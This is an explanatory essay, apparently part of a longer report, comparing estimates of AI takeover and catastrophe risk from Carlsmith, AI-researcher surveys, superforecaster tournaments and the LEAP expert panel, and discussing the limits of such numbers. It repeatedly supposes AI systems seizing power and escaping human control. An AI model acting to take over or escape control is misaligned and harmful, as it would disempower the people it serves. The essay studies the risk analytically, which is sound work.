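Others object that writers on takeover accept some of the steps too easily. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that most of the discussion tries to show that AI systems might seize vast amounts of power. Showing that this would leave people powerless takes a further argument. Carlsmith gives his last premise a probability of 95% but admits that he hasn't thought about it very much. He also notes that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for worrying about it, and that detailed visions of the future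 like his are usually wrong.

The two objections imply opposite biases, and nobody knows which is larger. The calculation is most useful for finding where people disagree. Two people whose totals are 0.3% and 21% may find that they disagree only about how hard alignment is and whether people would recover from a disaster.

### What AI researchers say

The largest survey described in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* took place in October 2023, before most of the developments that now shape the debate. Its 2,778 respondents had all recently published at leading AI venues. Everyone answered a general question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Randomly chosen groups then answered one of three questions about extinction.

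| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| People's inability to control AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |

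Only the last question is about loss of control. The others also cover a war or pandemic that people started with the help of AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so answers to the last question should have been no higher than answers to the others, but their median was twice as high. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same mistake about an invasion of Poland.

Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see how the two dates could be 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues point out that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

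Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) found that 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Only about 15% of the researchers who received the survey answered it, and one reader argued that those who were unconcerned about AI might not have opened it. Depending on what the non-respondents thought, the share among everyone who received the survey could in principle be anywhere from 9% to 94%. Neither extreme is likely, because Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. But that comparison can't rule out that worried researchers were keener to reply.

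Other groups can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard that used almost the same wording as the second question in the table. The audience's median before the event was about 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and they answered more than two years after the researchers, when AI was considerably more advanced. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100.

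### Experts against forecasters

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events over short periods, such as elections. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They discussed their forecasts for months and had incentives to persuade one another. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the two groups as having different claims to knowledge about humanity's future.

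The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The organisers also asked about catastrophes, which Ezra Karger defines as events that kill at least 10% of humanity within five years (80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which had 339 experts from industry, universities and policy when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues introduced it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about AI catastrophes of the same size (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). This time the experts answered for two possible worlds, one in which AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and one in which it matches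 or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even in the rapid world, the 2026 experts' median for 2100 was slightly below that of the 2022 experts, despite four more years of AI progress. The two panels contain different people, so this doesn't mean that experts have become less worried, but it does suggest that the choice of panel can affect the estimate as much as those four years of progress.

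These figures estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which may be very different from the chance of a takeover. They could include an accident with automated weapons but would exclude a takeover that left everyone alive. Greenblatt thinks about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction. If he is right, a 3% chance of extinction through takeover would imply about a 12% chance of takeover.

Superforecasters no longer look consistently less worried about AI than experts. In the 2026 survey, their median estimate of the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters also expect AI to succeed 80% of the time at eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years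 earlier than experts do.

Concerned people and sceptics differ most in their estimates when organisers choose them because they disagree. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 participants. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

### When panels and headlines disagree

Experts in a 2026 study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland gave much higher short-term figures than those in LEAP. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years at about 20%, where "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026).

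The LEAP experts also thought that if a harmful event of the smaller kind happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Combined with their 62%, this gives about a 16% chance by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25). The other panel therefore gave a higher probability to something like a million deaths than the LEAP experts gave to 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The definitions are not precise enough for an exact comparison, but it is unlikely that both panels are right.

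Reports of these surveys can also confuse probabilities with shares of people. The International Business Times headline turned the 20% probability into "one in five" scientists who think that AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar mistake with LEAP. It had asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as a probability. It changed the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the probability of a majority choosing it would be zero, not 23%.

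### The case against numbers

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10–20% but told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him alongside Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who says 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Their estimates are not directly comparable, because some of these people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

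Estimates of the probability of AI takeover lack the three usual grounds for trusting a probability. No takeover has ever happened, so nobody can count how often they occur, as insurers do with house fires. There is no tested theory to predict one, like the laws astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. And nobody has a record of forecasting similar events, whereas a weather forecaster can show that it rained on about 30% of the days when the forecast said 30%.

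A track record for these forecasts would be almost impossible to build. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave a 99.88% chance of reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe, and the concerned group gave 80%. That outcome would therefore favour the sceptics' forecast by only 1.25 to 1 (0.9988 ÷ 0.80). A catastrophe would favour the concerned group's forecast by 167 to 1, but it might leave no one alive to check the forecasts.

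Forecasters can at least test their predictions of AI progress, and experts have often expected it to be slower than it was. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. The LEAP experts later gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize. AI did so in November 2026, when it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. One early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast, but both results suggest that experts underestimated the pace. Their own answers imply that faster progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely by 2100. Experts could still overestimate on other questions. Breezyscroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, who cites a 2012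 study in which experts' long-term predictions about AI were no more accurate than the public's.

Carlsmith accepts that his figures are unstable but prefers them to phrases such as "significant risk", because numbers make it easier to see where people disagree. He also argues that people bet on the future through their actions, even if they never write down a forecast. A government that ignores the risk of takeover is acting as if the chance were very low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly holds that no objective probability is available, but experts' subjective estimates can still help set priorities.

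This defence works for rough comparisons. We can reasonably treat a risk that many informed people put above 1% very differently from one that almost everyone puts below one in a million. Basing a decision on the difference between 5% and 10% is much less reasonable, because a change of wording was enough to double a median estimate.

### Plausible is not the same as probable

Some researchers avoid probabilities and judge only whether a takeover is plausible. An outcome is plausible if a believable series of causes leads to it and nothing known rules it out. Several incompatible outcomes can all be plausible, even though their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Uuk and colleagues' verdict of "weakly plausible" is one such judgement.

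Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 survey that readers could easily mistake for an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Of 327 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents could agree whether they thought the chance was 1% or 60%, so the result doesn't show how likely they considered such a catastrophe.

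Verbal warnings are just as hard to interpret. In September 2026, Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. His warning concerns takeover more directly than most of the surveys do, but readers have to guess whether "meaningful" means 2% or 30%. The Anthropic safety researcher in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gave a number for the next ten years, but it was for human extinction, not loss of control.

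People can agree on what to do about the risk without agreeing on its exact probability. Katja Grace considers researchers' general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" much more informative than the exact percentage. In her team's 2023 survey, 35% of researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026, more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The questions and samples differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.
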